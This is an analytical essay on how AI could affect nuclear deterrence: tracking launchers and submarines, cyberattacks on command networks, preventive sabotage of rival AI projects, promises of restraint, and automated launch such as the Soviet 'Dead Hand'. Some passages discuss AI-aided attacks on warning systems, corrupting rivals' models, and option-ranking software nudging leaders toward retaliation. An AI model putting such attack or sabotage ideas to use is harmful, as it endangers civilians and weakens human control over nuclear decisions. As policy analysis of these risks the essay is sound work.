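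Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) gives two reasons to expect missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. First, there is a limit to what software can extract from noisy data. A navy that sets it to catch fainter sounds also gets more false alarms, and the range at which submarines can hear one another seems to be shrinking despite better processing. Second, sensors help the defender more than the attacker. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions", protected waters near home where they can maintain sensors and threaten intruders. American submarines need less protection because they can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean.

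Submarines have not always been so hard to find. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy, who cites this case, adds that the Americans never became able to destroy the whole Soviet deterrent at once.

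### From a position to a hit

An attacker that has found a launcher must still track it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and each step has the chance of success shown here.

| Chance of finding a launcher | Chance that each of the three later steps works | Launchers that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 57 |
| 95% | 95% | 19 |
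| 100% | 95% | 14 |
| 99% | 99% | 4 |

In the third row the software finds every launcher, but 14 still survive because tracking, communication and the strike each fail one time in twenty. AI can speed up the first two steps, but the truck keeps moving while the missile is in the air. Mistakes may also come in groups. If one type of decoy fools the software, the attacker may miss many launchers at once, and the attacker can't discover this beforehand because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

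Even a few warheads that survived a first strike could do terrible damage. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads, about 31 would remain. A single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore think most leaders would refuse to strike first without complete certainty, which AI can't provide.

That may be too comforting. Tan writes the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike as

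V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy completely, D is the harm from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. With D = 100 and I = 1, the prize must be worth 1,920 when π is 5 per cent, 102 when π is 50 per cent, and only about 6 when π is 95 per cent. A leader who coolly weighed the odds might accept a small chance of disaster.

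A leader who thought war was coming anyway might accept much worse odds. The threshold for preemption, f/(f + a), falls as counterforce improves, even if the strike would be far from perfect. Winter-Levy and Lalwani may well be right that nobody will try to disarm a major power out of the blue, but AI could still make a frightened government more willing to fire first.

More accurate weapons have a similar effect. Pimpale cites a 2017 article by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on missile accuracy. If missiles landed within metres of their targets, attackers could use much smaller warheads, and a counterforce strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Fewer deaths would reduce the moral and political part of f.

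### Command networks and missile defences

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them, so better tracking makes no difference. Computer networks are more vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken NC3, mainly because it could delay retaliation while other forces hunt for launchers and submarines. Pimpale doubts that anyone could take over a warning system outright. But Anthropic's Mythos model has already shown that AI can find software flaws, and an attacker might use these to confuse operators or make them distrust their screens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also notes the threat to command and control, but acknowledges that AI could improve cybersecurity.

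The attacker can't test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. The victim may also have arranged to retaliate without new orders. A British submarine commander who judges that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain instructions to launch.

Faster missiles could shorten warning times. Pimpale expects submarine-launched missiles on low, flat trajectories to cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes. In the earlier timing example, a program took 4 minutes to confirm an alarm and a launch order took 5, so a leader facing such a missile would have 1 minute to decide.

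Missile defence would have to stop whatever the victim still launched. Winter-Levy writes that an American system could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Decoys usually cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration take up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three if AI did all that work for free. The rest of the fall would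 have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same, but Pruet and colleagues observe that many groups are not far behind the few countries that produce the most advanced models.

### Does faster research change the answer?

Some of the reassuring arguments rest on old forecasts. Horowitz illustrates the uncertainty about AI's progress with a 2017 survey in which researchers predicted, on average, that an algorithm would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Horowitz concedes that second-strike forces would face greater risks if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has advanced faster, but the related technologies, such as batteries and undersea communications, have not obviously kept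 up.

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. Navies would then gain a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the thought experiment exposes a weakness in Stefanick's estimate, which relies on sensors improving in parallel on both sides.

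Arguments about physics and hardware are stronger. A computer can produce a proof alone, but a sensor network needs batteries, cables and ships, and its owner must test it against submarines that are trying to escape. The United States doesn't expect to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation until 2028. Winter-Levy suggests comparing how fast AI produces a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. Adapting is slow too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that states generally take a very long time to modify strategic defence systems, and that constant innovation might preserve deterrence but lead to an arms race.

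The pace of AI therefore matters most in analysing intelligence that a state already has and in breaking into networks, because software alone can improve both. A state might get better at them within months without its rival noticing. The rival would have to guess how capable the state had become, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression of being trackable might undermine deterrence. Pimpale expects worried states to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning before anyone has finished building the means to disarm them.

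### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

The reasoning behind preventive attack is different. Some writers expect the first state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to gain a "decisive strategic advantage" and be able to impose its will on everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks that a lead of only months could be enough and that the advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents.

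The threshold formula covers this case if p stands for the chance that the rival will gain such an advantage and use it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, give the lagging state two possible losses: c if it fights now, and a larger loss V if the leader later dominates it. Attacking a leader that would have behaved well costs c, so f = c. Attacking one that would have dominated saves V − c, so a = V − c. The threshold becomes

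p* = c / V

If the lagging state would lose 40 from war and 100 from domination, it attacks once p, its estimated probability of being dominated, exceeds 0.4. Patell and Guest point out that p combines three beliefs: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, and that the leader would use it against others. If the lagging state gives each belief an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, p is 0.51 and the state attacks. If the last belief drops to 50 per cent, p is 0.32 and the state waits.

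The speed of AI progress affects a state's incentive to attack first. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI's benefits arrive gradually with one in which they arrive abruptly. A state that falls behind gradually would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly, a state that falls behind has a stronger reason to attack, because it could lose everything by waiting.

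If the leader has nuclear weapons, however, c includes nuclear retaliation, which may be nearly as bad as domination and bring the threshold close to 1. History also gives some reason to doubt that states would attack first. When the United States alone had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. This is only one case, but it suggests that governments may hold back even when they can see that they are losing an advantage.

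### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage would cost less than war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build on this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Their argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of it could endanger everybody.
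2. Rivals can tell when a project is approaching that point.
3. They can disable the project.
4. They would rather do so than accept the outcome.
5. Each state knows this and holds back, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and his co-authors say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, as Cold War analysts did with mutual assured destruction. They say they do not advocate attacks and that the arrangement needs careful maintenance.

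Critics dispute whether technology would bring such complete dominance. Winter-Levy observes that the United States lost to both North Vietnam and the Taliban despite having far better technology. But as Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation has pointed out, a state may attack out of mistaken fear, so the danger exists even if technology wouldn't bring such dominance. Analysts also disagree about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a RAND team led by Zachary Burdette at the low end.

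The second step looks weakest. Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state can't convey a clear threat if it can't describe the forbidden system or the signs that a rival is close to building it. Development may have no obvious threshold, and a finished model might still be far from military use. Lonergan thinks deterring particular military uses of AI is more feasible than deterring its development.

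Sabotage itself is plausible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes options escalating from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. These are imperfect guides to a contest between major nuclear powers, because Germany was already at war with its saboteurs and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Lonergan grants that threats to data centres, power supplies and chips could influence a rival. But if companies learned to resist cyberattacks, only physical attacks would remain, and Pimpale thinks those would probably start wars.

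A state that loses little by sabotaging a rival also has a lower threshold for acting. If it loses 5 by sabotaging and 100 by being dominated, sabotage is worthwhile once p passes 0.05. This makes the threat credible, but it means that states might act on slight suspicion and misjudge how the victim will respond. Timing adds to the danger. Pimpale notes that sabotage works only if it comes early, since a state with a large lead will already have trained its most capable systems. MAIM therefore describes the temptation to attack first better than it describes a stable peace. It relies on a state moving first, on uncertain evidence about what is happening inside a rival's data centres, whereas mutual assured destruction threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see.

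### Making it safer to wait

Survivable forces lower both sides' a and raise the rival's f. The simplest way to get them is to build more launchers, so that more survive a first strike, but a rival may see the build-up as preparation for an attack and build more too. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press report a Pentagon projection that China will have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035. The Arms Control Association describes the United States, China and Russia as seeking to fill "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps". If Pimpale is right about costs, a country behind in AI would also pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to defeat it.

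Bastions protect submarines without adding warheads, but Stefanick notes that the ships, aircraft and attack submarines assigned to guard a bastion are less available for other missions. Cheaper local sensors and mines might free some of those ships. Neighbours may also misread the deployment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that countries around the South China Sea could interpret China's efforts to protect its submarines as a bid for regional dominance.

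Decoys and concealment cost much less and don't require AI as good as the rival's. They make the rival less confident in its strike, which raises its f and lowers its a. Lonergan reports that the defence analyst Edward Geist thinks AI may help hiders more than seekers and become a "fog of war machine". But dummy launchers would make a state's real ones harder to count in any future treaty. Shooting down the rival's satellites in a crisis would also hide launchers, but it would look like the start of an attack and raise p.

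Better-protected command links lower a state's own a, because its leaders can wait without fearing that an attack will cut them off from their forces. The state pays for duplicate networks, equipment that doesn't share the same software, and reviews to find weaknesses that AI could exploit. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend such reviews now, however AI develops. Protecting command links looks like the most worthwhile of these measures, since it threatens nobody and needs no agreement. Handing launch authority to a machine might also guarantee retaliation, but humans would give up control over the decision to launch.

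### Leaving a rival's deterrent alone

States could also agree, or decide alone, not to track missile submarines or attack NC3. The rival's *a* would fall because it would have less reason to fear losing its forces. The state that held back would give up some ability to limit damage to itself in a nuclear war, so its *f* would rise and its *a* would fall. Giving up that ability makes the measure stabilising, but it is also why armed forces dislike it.

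At sea, avoiding threats to China's missile submarines may weaken the United States more in a conventional war than in a nuclear one. China's attack submarines share waters with its missile submarines, so an American captain hunting the attack submarines may threaten the missile submarines by accident. Stefanick quotes the political scientist David Logan, who suggests that the United States might have to accept some conventional disadvantage to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Not all American admirals have agreed. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed missile submarines "must be countered". But the navy now has fewer submarines to spare for hunting them. It had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and it would need them elsewhere in a long conventional war.

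A state that left a rival's command networks alone would give up secret access that might be useful in a war. Such access is dangerous in a crisis because the victim can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. The victim also can't easily see that a rival has stopped, so this restraint lowers p less than a visible change in submarine patrols does.

Pimpale argues that the leading state has no incentive to join a treaty from which only the laggard gains. But the leader would gain too, because a rival that is confident it could retaliate after a first strike has less reason to launch on warning, and so is less likely to destroy the leader's cities because of a false alarm.

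### Can the leader promise restraint?

The leading state could also try to lower p by convincing its rivals that it would never use a decisive advantage to destroy their independence. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. In their model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The government sends a signal, then the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

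Spending money to show goodwill doesn't work in this model. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination is worth 100 to an aggressive government, a penalty of 30, such as a scandal, won't stop it. A large enough penalty reassures the rival without revealing anything about American intentions, because both types of government would make the promise and keep it.

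Patell and Guest identify two main ways such promises can fail. In a "power shift", AI makes a country so much richer and stronger that a penalty that seems huge today becomes trivial to it, and other states may be unable to impose the penalty at all. In a "type shift", an aggressive government replaces a restrained one, or the restrained government's members change their minds once domination becomes easy.

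Patell and Guest's near-term proposals would somewhat limit the president's freedom of action. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave. Congress could demand fuller reports on secret AI-derived weapons and require consultation before a first strike. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an automated first strike might do neither. New rules could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

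Stronger guarantees would require large sacrifices or new inventions. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. An aggressive U.S. government might try to seize them back, but it would then have to strike two targets at once. Another option is "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. These would work only if they made up a large part of the arsenal and neither side could fool their sensors. A limit on where a missile can fly would be simpler, because it would depend only on the missile's own position. Any guarantee built into today's AI could also fail if that AI helped design a successor that lacked the guarantee.

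Another proposal, meant to deter the United States from starting a preventive war, would automatically shut down important American military systems if it struck first. But an enemy that learned to fake the trigger could disable American forces before attacking them. This would lower the enemy's f and raise its a, which might lead it to start a preemptive war.

Restraint is least convincing when rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. Reassurance then only has to bring p below the threshold, as in the example where p fell from 0.51 to 0.32, and the reassurance needn't last forever if the rival expects to catch up. More careful language might also help, with little downside. Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn governments against describing AI as a "wonder weapon". Officials who took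 that advice would lose a useful argument for bigger budgets, but rivals would have less reason to fear an advantage that may never exist.

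## Why would a state hand escalation decisions to machines?

An automatic system could fire nuclear weapons whenever its sensors indicated an attack. In a less automated system, software would classify an alarm as real and an officer would pass that assessment on. Governments have four main motives for giving machines a larger role in these decisions. Conventional war may become too fast for leaders to follow, and a surprise attack may cut them off from their weapons. Autocrats may trust software more than their own officers. A rival may also believe a threat that a machine will carry out, even if it would dismiss the same threat from a person.

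### Speed

Armed forces buy AI partly to act faster than their enemies. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Nuclear targeting doesn't require this pace, because most targets are large and chosen in advance, which leaves little searching for software to speed up.

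The pressure on nuclear forces is indirect. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders may fear losing a fast conventional war before they can think properly about nuclear weapons. Their greatest fear is decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or severs their links to its forces. Suppose leaders need 30 minutes to consult one another, and the enemy can cut their communications in 20. They could adopt launch on warning, or pre-delegate authority to a commander or a machine. Either way, they would decide before they knew much about the attack.

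Newer missiles shorten the time further. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and respond, by AI Frontiers' estimate, and boost-glide weapons could reduce this to less than ten. The defender sees these weapons later because they steer around sensors, not because they fly much faster than ballistic missiles. Leaders also make worse decisions when rushed. American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, and had time to drop them.

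Fast machines can also make mistakes before anyone can stop them. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. The market recovered, but the deaths and destruction from a mistaken attack on a city could not be reversed.

Speed alone is a weak reason to automate escalation decisions. Horowitz notes that nuclear war plans already assume that a conventional war has gone badly and that time is short. A leader with a secure second strike can still wait. The reason becomes strong when a fast conventional attack could also destroy the state's nuclear forces or the links used to control them.

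### Vulnerability

Horowitz's central claim is that the more confidence a state has in its second-strike capability, the fewer dangerous risks it will take with AI in its nuclear forces. Suppose an automatic launch system would make retaliation after a surprise attack 99 per cent certain. A state that is already 95 per cent sure it could retaliate gains 4 percentage points, while one that puts its chances at 40 per cent gains 59. Both run the same risk that the system will fire by mistake, but the less confident state has much more reason to accept it.

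The United States fits this pattern. Its submarines give it a reliable second strike, and its officials have shown little enthusiasm for automation. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew and that he liked "the man in the loop". In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

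Russia is harder to explain because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, yet it has announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that might wait for years off an enemy's coast, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear bombers without crews. Horowitz argues that Russia considers itself weaker than the United States in conventional forces and may therefore rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it stretches the thesis, because it attributes Russia's behavior to dependence on nuclear weapons rather than doubts about surviving a first strike. Poseidon is also weak evidence of delegation, since a drone without a crew may still need an order from the president before it attacks.

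North Korea and Pakistan are the most worrying cases because both have small arsenals and much stronger rivals. Horowitz suggests that they might be more tempted by automation, but this is a prediction, and there is no public evidence that either has automated a launch decision. The temptation could grow after attacks like India's strikes in May 2025, which hit Pakistani bases with nuclear roles and gave Pakistan's government reason to wonder whether its orders would reach its forces next time.

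The best historical evidence comes from the Soviet Union. In the late 1960s, a high-level commission convened to settle a dispute between missile designers recommended a "deep second strike", meaning that Soviet forces would absorb an attack and then retaliate. The Soviet Union also considered launch on warning in this period but rejected it, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Soviet planners could tolerate heavy losses. In one document, they assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The Soviet Union saw less need to launch quickly because it expected to be able to retaliate, as Horowitz's thesis would predict.

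### What the Soviet Union built

A deep second strike works only if somebody is alive to order it and the order reaches the missiles. The Soviet Union prepared for the loss of its leaders and communication links with backup command posts and Perimeter, which it tested in 1984. Podvig describes Perimeter as a communication system. If an attack destroyed the normal links, special rockets would broadcast the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. The leaders could authorise a reserve command post in advance to issue that order. Its officers would first have to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

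The dispute is over whether a machine could have taken the last step. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told an American interviewer in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed a "Dead Hand" trigger for the command rockets, using seismic, light and radiation sensors (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon). Surikov said that his institute's director and the Communist Party secretary for military industry approved the design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on another general's advice and it "was never realized".

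Other witnesses disagreed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that General Andrian Danilevich said the armed forces had explored automatic systems but halted the work because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger did enter service, but only for use in a crisis. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, infers from the interviews that the system may have been fully automatic.

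A 1985 document supports Surikov. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He is unlikely to have written this if the system already existed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), which reproduces the complaint, concludes that Moscow never built such a system. The record is too thin for certainty, and some of the witnesses were recalling secret work years later. But most likely, a few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision, under instructions given before the leaders died.

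Fear of decapitation led to a proposal for automatic retaliation, as one would expect from Horowitz's thesis. But the proposal was not adopted, because the soldiers who would have had to live with the machine distrusted it.

### The false alarm of 1983

Advocates of keeping people in charge usually cite the false alarm of September 1983. In the popular version, Stanislav Petrov prevented a nuclear war by refusing to believe his computer's warning. This version assumes that Soviet forces were ready to fire on a warning, which Podvig disputes. He considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

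The Oko satellite system had been in service for less than a year. Its algorithm reported one missile launch and then several more, and the alarm seems to have travelled automatically up to the General Staff. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack without warning, or with so few missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. He told the command centre above him that the alarm was false. Investigators later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

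Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command, and that Soviet leaders might have retaliated at once if he had. In Podvig's account, the warning had already gone up the chain without him, and he added his opinion of it.

At least three command centres stood above Petrov's, including the General Staff's, according to a post by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). If all of them had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a "preliminary command". Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime, and the preliminary command connected the links that would let them receive one. The leaders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch.

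Some Soviet sources don't support such a calm picture. Surikov told Hines that the basic posture was preemption, because the best-informed leaders didn't believe that their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Burr and Savranskaya also describe a growing emphasis on launch on warning, and say that preemption remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Podvig accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, but bases his case on how the command procedure worked. That seems a better guide to the events of 1983 than an engineer's view of what the leaders privately preferred. Even so, no document shows what the leaders would have done that night if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

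Lesser-known incidents are better evidence of how human judgement works. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile force. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Thirty copies of the same program would probably all have carried out the order. In January 1978 a radar commander ran a training program without telling his superiors, and it showed a Chinese missile attack. The alarm reached the General Staff, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

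These officers were sceptical partly because their equipment was unreliable. A better warning system would produce fewer false alarms, but automation bias might make its operators less ready to question those that remained. Petrov's good sense is hard to reproduce, but any nuclear-armed state can copy the procedure his superiors followed, under which no single alarm could trigger a launch.

### Regime security

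Autocrats have to worry about their own armed forces as well as the enemy's. Many practise "coup-proofing", which means promoting officers for loyalty over skill and setting rival units to watch each other. Horowitz argues that such leaders may come to prefer software to officers. An officer might refuse to launch nuclear weapons because he secretly opposes the regime. If a program passed the leader's order straight to the missiles, fewer people could refuse.

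AI Frontiers draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to let anyone or anything else make a major decision. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions.

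These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. An autocrat has good reason to use machines to ensure that his orders are carried out, and equally good reason to keep issuing those orders himself. But automating obedience is dangerous because it removes the people who might notice that an order makes no sense, such as the crews who ignored the mistaken alert in the 1970s. It might also create a new threat to the regime, since the engineers who maintain the program could become as powerful as the generals it replaced.

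There is little evidence that regime type matters much in practice. The Soviet Union was an autocracy that feared decapitation, yet its most senior soldier turned down the automatic trigger. An American dead hand has had public advocates, even though the United States is a democracy.

### Bargaining

A state may also automate to frighten others, like the driver in the game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out against a nuclear-armed rival would invite destruction. Leaders have tried to make them more believable by raising alert levels, staking their reputation in public or giving launch authority to junior officers. In all these cases, a person still has to choose to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a machine removes much of this doubt, because a computer doesn't take into account whether an attack is suicidal unless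 someone has programmed it to.

A secret machine can guarantee retaliation, but the threat deters the other side only if they know about the machine and believe it is switched on. Belyakov understood this in 1985, when he proposed activating the system in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". Perimeter, however, was secret, and outsiders learned the first details only in 1993.

Belyakov wanted to discourage a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that a state could use the same device for aggression, by invading a neighbour and threatening automatic nuclear attack on anyone who came to its defence. A secure second strike would not remove this motive, because an aggressor with invulnerable submarines could gain just as much from seeming unable to call off the attack.

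### An experiment on automated threats

No state has made such a threat, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups learned that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order, and those in the automated version also learned that the system was on.

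The researchers surveyed the public twice and then members of parliament (MPs). For the second and third surveys, they dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision because those sentences might have exaggerated the contrast. Each member of the public read one version of the threat, while each MP read both, in random order, because the sample of MPs was small. The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the human one.

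| Question | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is Russia to use a nuclear weapon if NATO fights? | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% for both threats) |
| Should Britain join NATO in using missiles or aircraft? | Less support | No clear difference | About 9 points less support |
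| How likely is an accidental nuclear launch? | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the human one. But 42 to 47 per cent supported crossing it, whichever version they read. The researchers had also expected the automated threat to increase support for military spending and nuclear weapons, which would harm Russia in the long run. They found no such effect, perhaps because any nuclear threat alarmed people so much that it hardly mattered whether it was automated.

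The MPs were less willing to fight when they faced the machine, even though they didn't think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer, and so preferred the safer course. Alternatively, the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented threat gave them a better excuse to back down. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither is quite the theory the researchers set out to test.

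Voters' answers may influence leaders. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none.

The evidence shows that an automated threat can make some people more cautious in an imagined crisis, but not that it would work on a cabinet. The scenario told respondents that the machine existed and was on, which ministers in a real crisis would have to guess. An MP who read both versions could also see exactly what had changed, and may have felt that the change ought to matter. The surveys cover one country and one aggressor, which is already famous for its "dead hand". They also leave out Russia's side of the choice, in which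 a leader would have to weigh a 9-point drop in British MPs' support for fighting against the risk that his own warning system would mistake an airliner for a strike aircraft.

### Would leaders give up control?

There is a strong case that no leader would accept that danger. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and Horowitz points out that a system which might fire by mistake doesn't work. Commanders also want to be able to stop a war from escalating, and an automatic trigger would take away that ability. AI Frontiers adds that politicians trust their own judgement and would not let a machine pick a Supreme Court judge, let alone start a nuclear war. That may explain why Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed so easily in 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons. Akhromeev's decision in the 1980s fits the same pattern.

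This argument is convincing for the decision to launch, but it applies less to the steps before it. A president who keeps the sole right to order an attack still depends on others to say whether missiles are coming, how many there are and what the options are. If software supplies that information and nobody has time to check it, the president's control is largely a formality.

Some of this delegation has already happened. The designers of the Soviet satellite system were proud that computers, not people, assessed its signals. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes similar work in the United States. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would merge data from satellites,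 radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts miss.

These tools could prevent false alarms and might have caught Oko's error. But Agahi notes that recognising a threat, unlike recognising a launch, requires political and military context. Petrov's most useful thought in 1983, that nobody starts a nuclear war with a handful of missiles, came from that context rather than from the satellite's picture.

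Software that presents options may influence a leader even more. According to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people in experiments on nuclear decisions choose not to launch when that option is listed, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't, even if they feel uneasy about it. A program that ranked three ways to strike back could therefore push a president towards nuclear war without having authority to launch. An armed force could easily reduce this risk by requiring every such list to include waiting and not launching at all.

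### Waiting for the explosion

A state can reduce many of these dangers without a treaty or help from its rivals. The most valuable change is to stop relying on being able to launch before enemy warheads land. Podvig considers the Soviet decision not to rely on launch on warning perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. If leaders intend to wait for an explosion before launching, a false alarm will not lead them to launch, because no explosion follows it.

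The two-step Soviet procedure made it easier for leaders who feared an attack to wait. They could respond by issuing the preliminary command, which prepared the forces to retaliate, without committing themselves to a launch. This carried some risk, because the command also gave the reserve command post authority to launch under certain conditions, and a rival who noticed the preparations might mistake them for the start of an attack.

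In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare for a "launch from under attack", meaning a launch after the first warheads had exploded but before the rest arrived. This saves more missiles than riding out the whole attack and still requires proof that the attack is real. The preparation was expensive because engineers had to harden the forces so that a missile could launch after nuclear warheads had hit neighbouring silos.

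Russia may since have moved away from this caution. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use once Russia had reliable data that ballistic missiles were on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep attackers uncertain and that the basic procedure has probably not changed. If so, Moscow is giving up some of the benefit of its restraint, because its rivals have to plan for the more dangerous posture.

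### More than one kind of sensor

A state that keeps the option of launching on warning can at least refuse to act on a warning from only one type of sensor. Satellites see the heat of a rocket's engine, and radar later sees the missile itself, so sunlight on a cloud should not deceive both. Suppose each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a large attack in a given month. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so in the same month is 1 in a million, and the chance that they do so at the same moment is even smaller.

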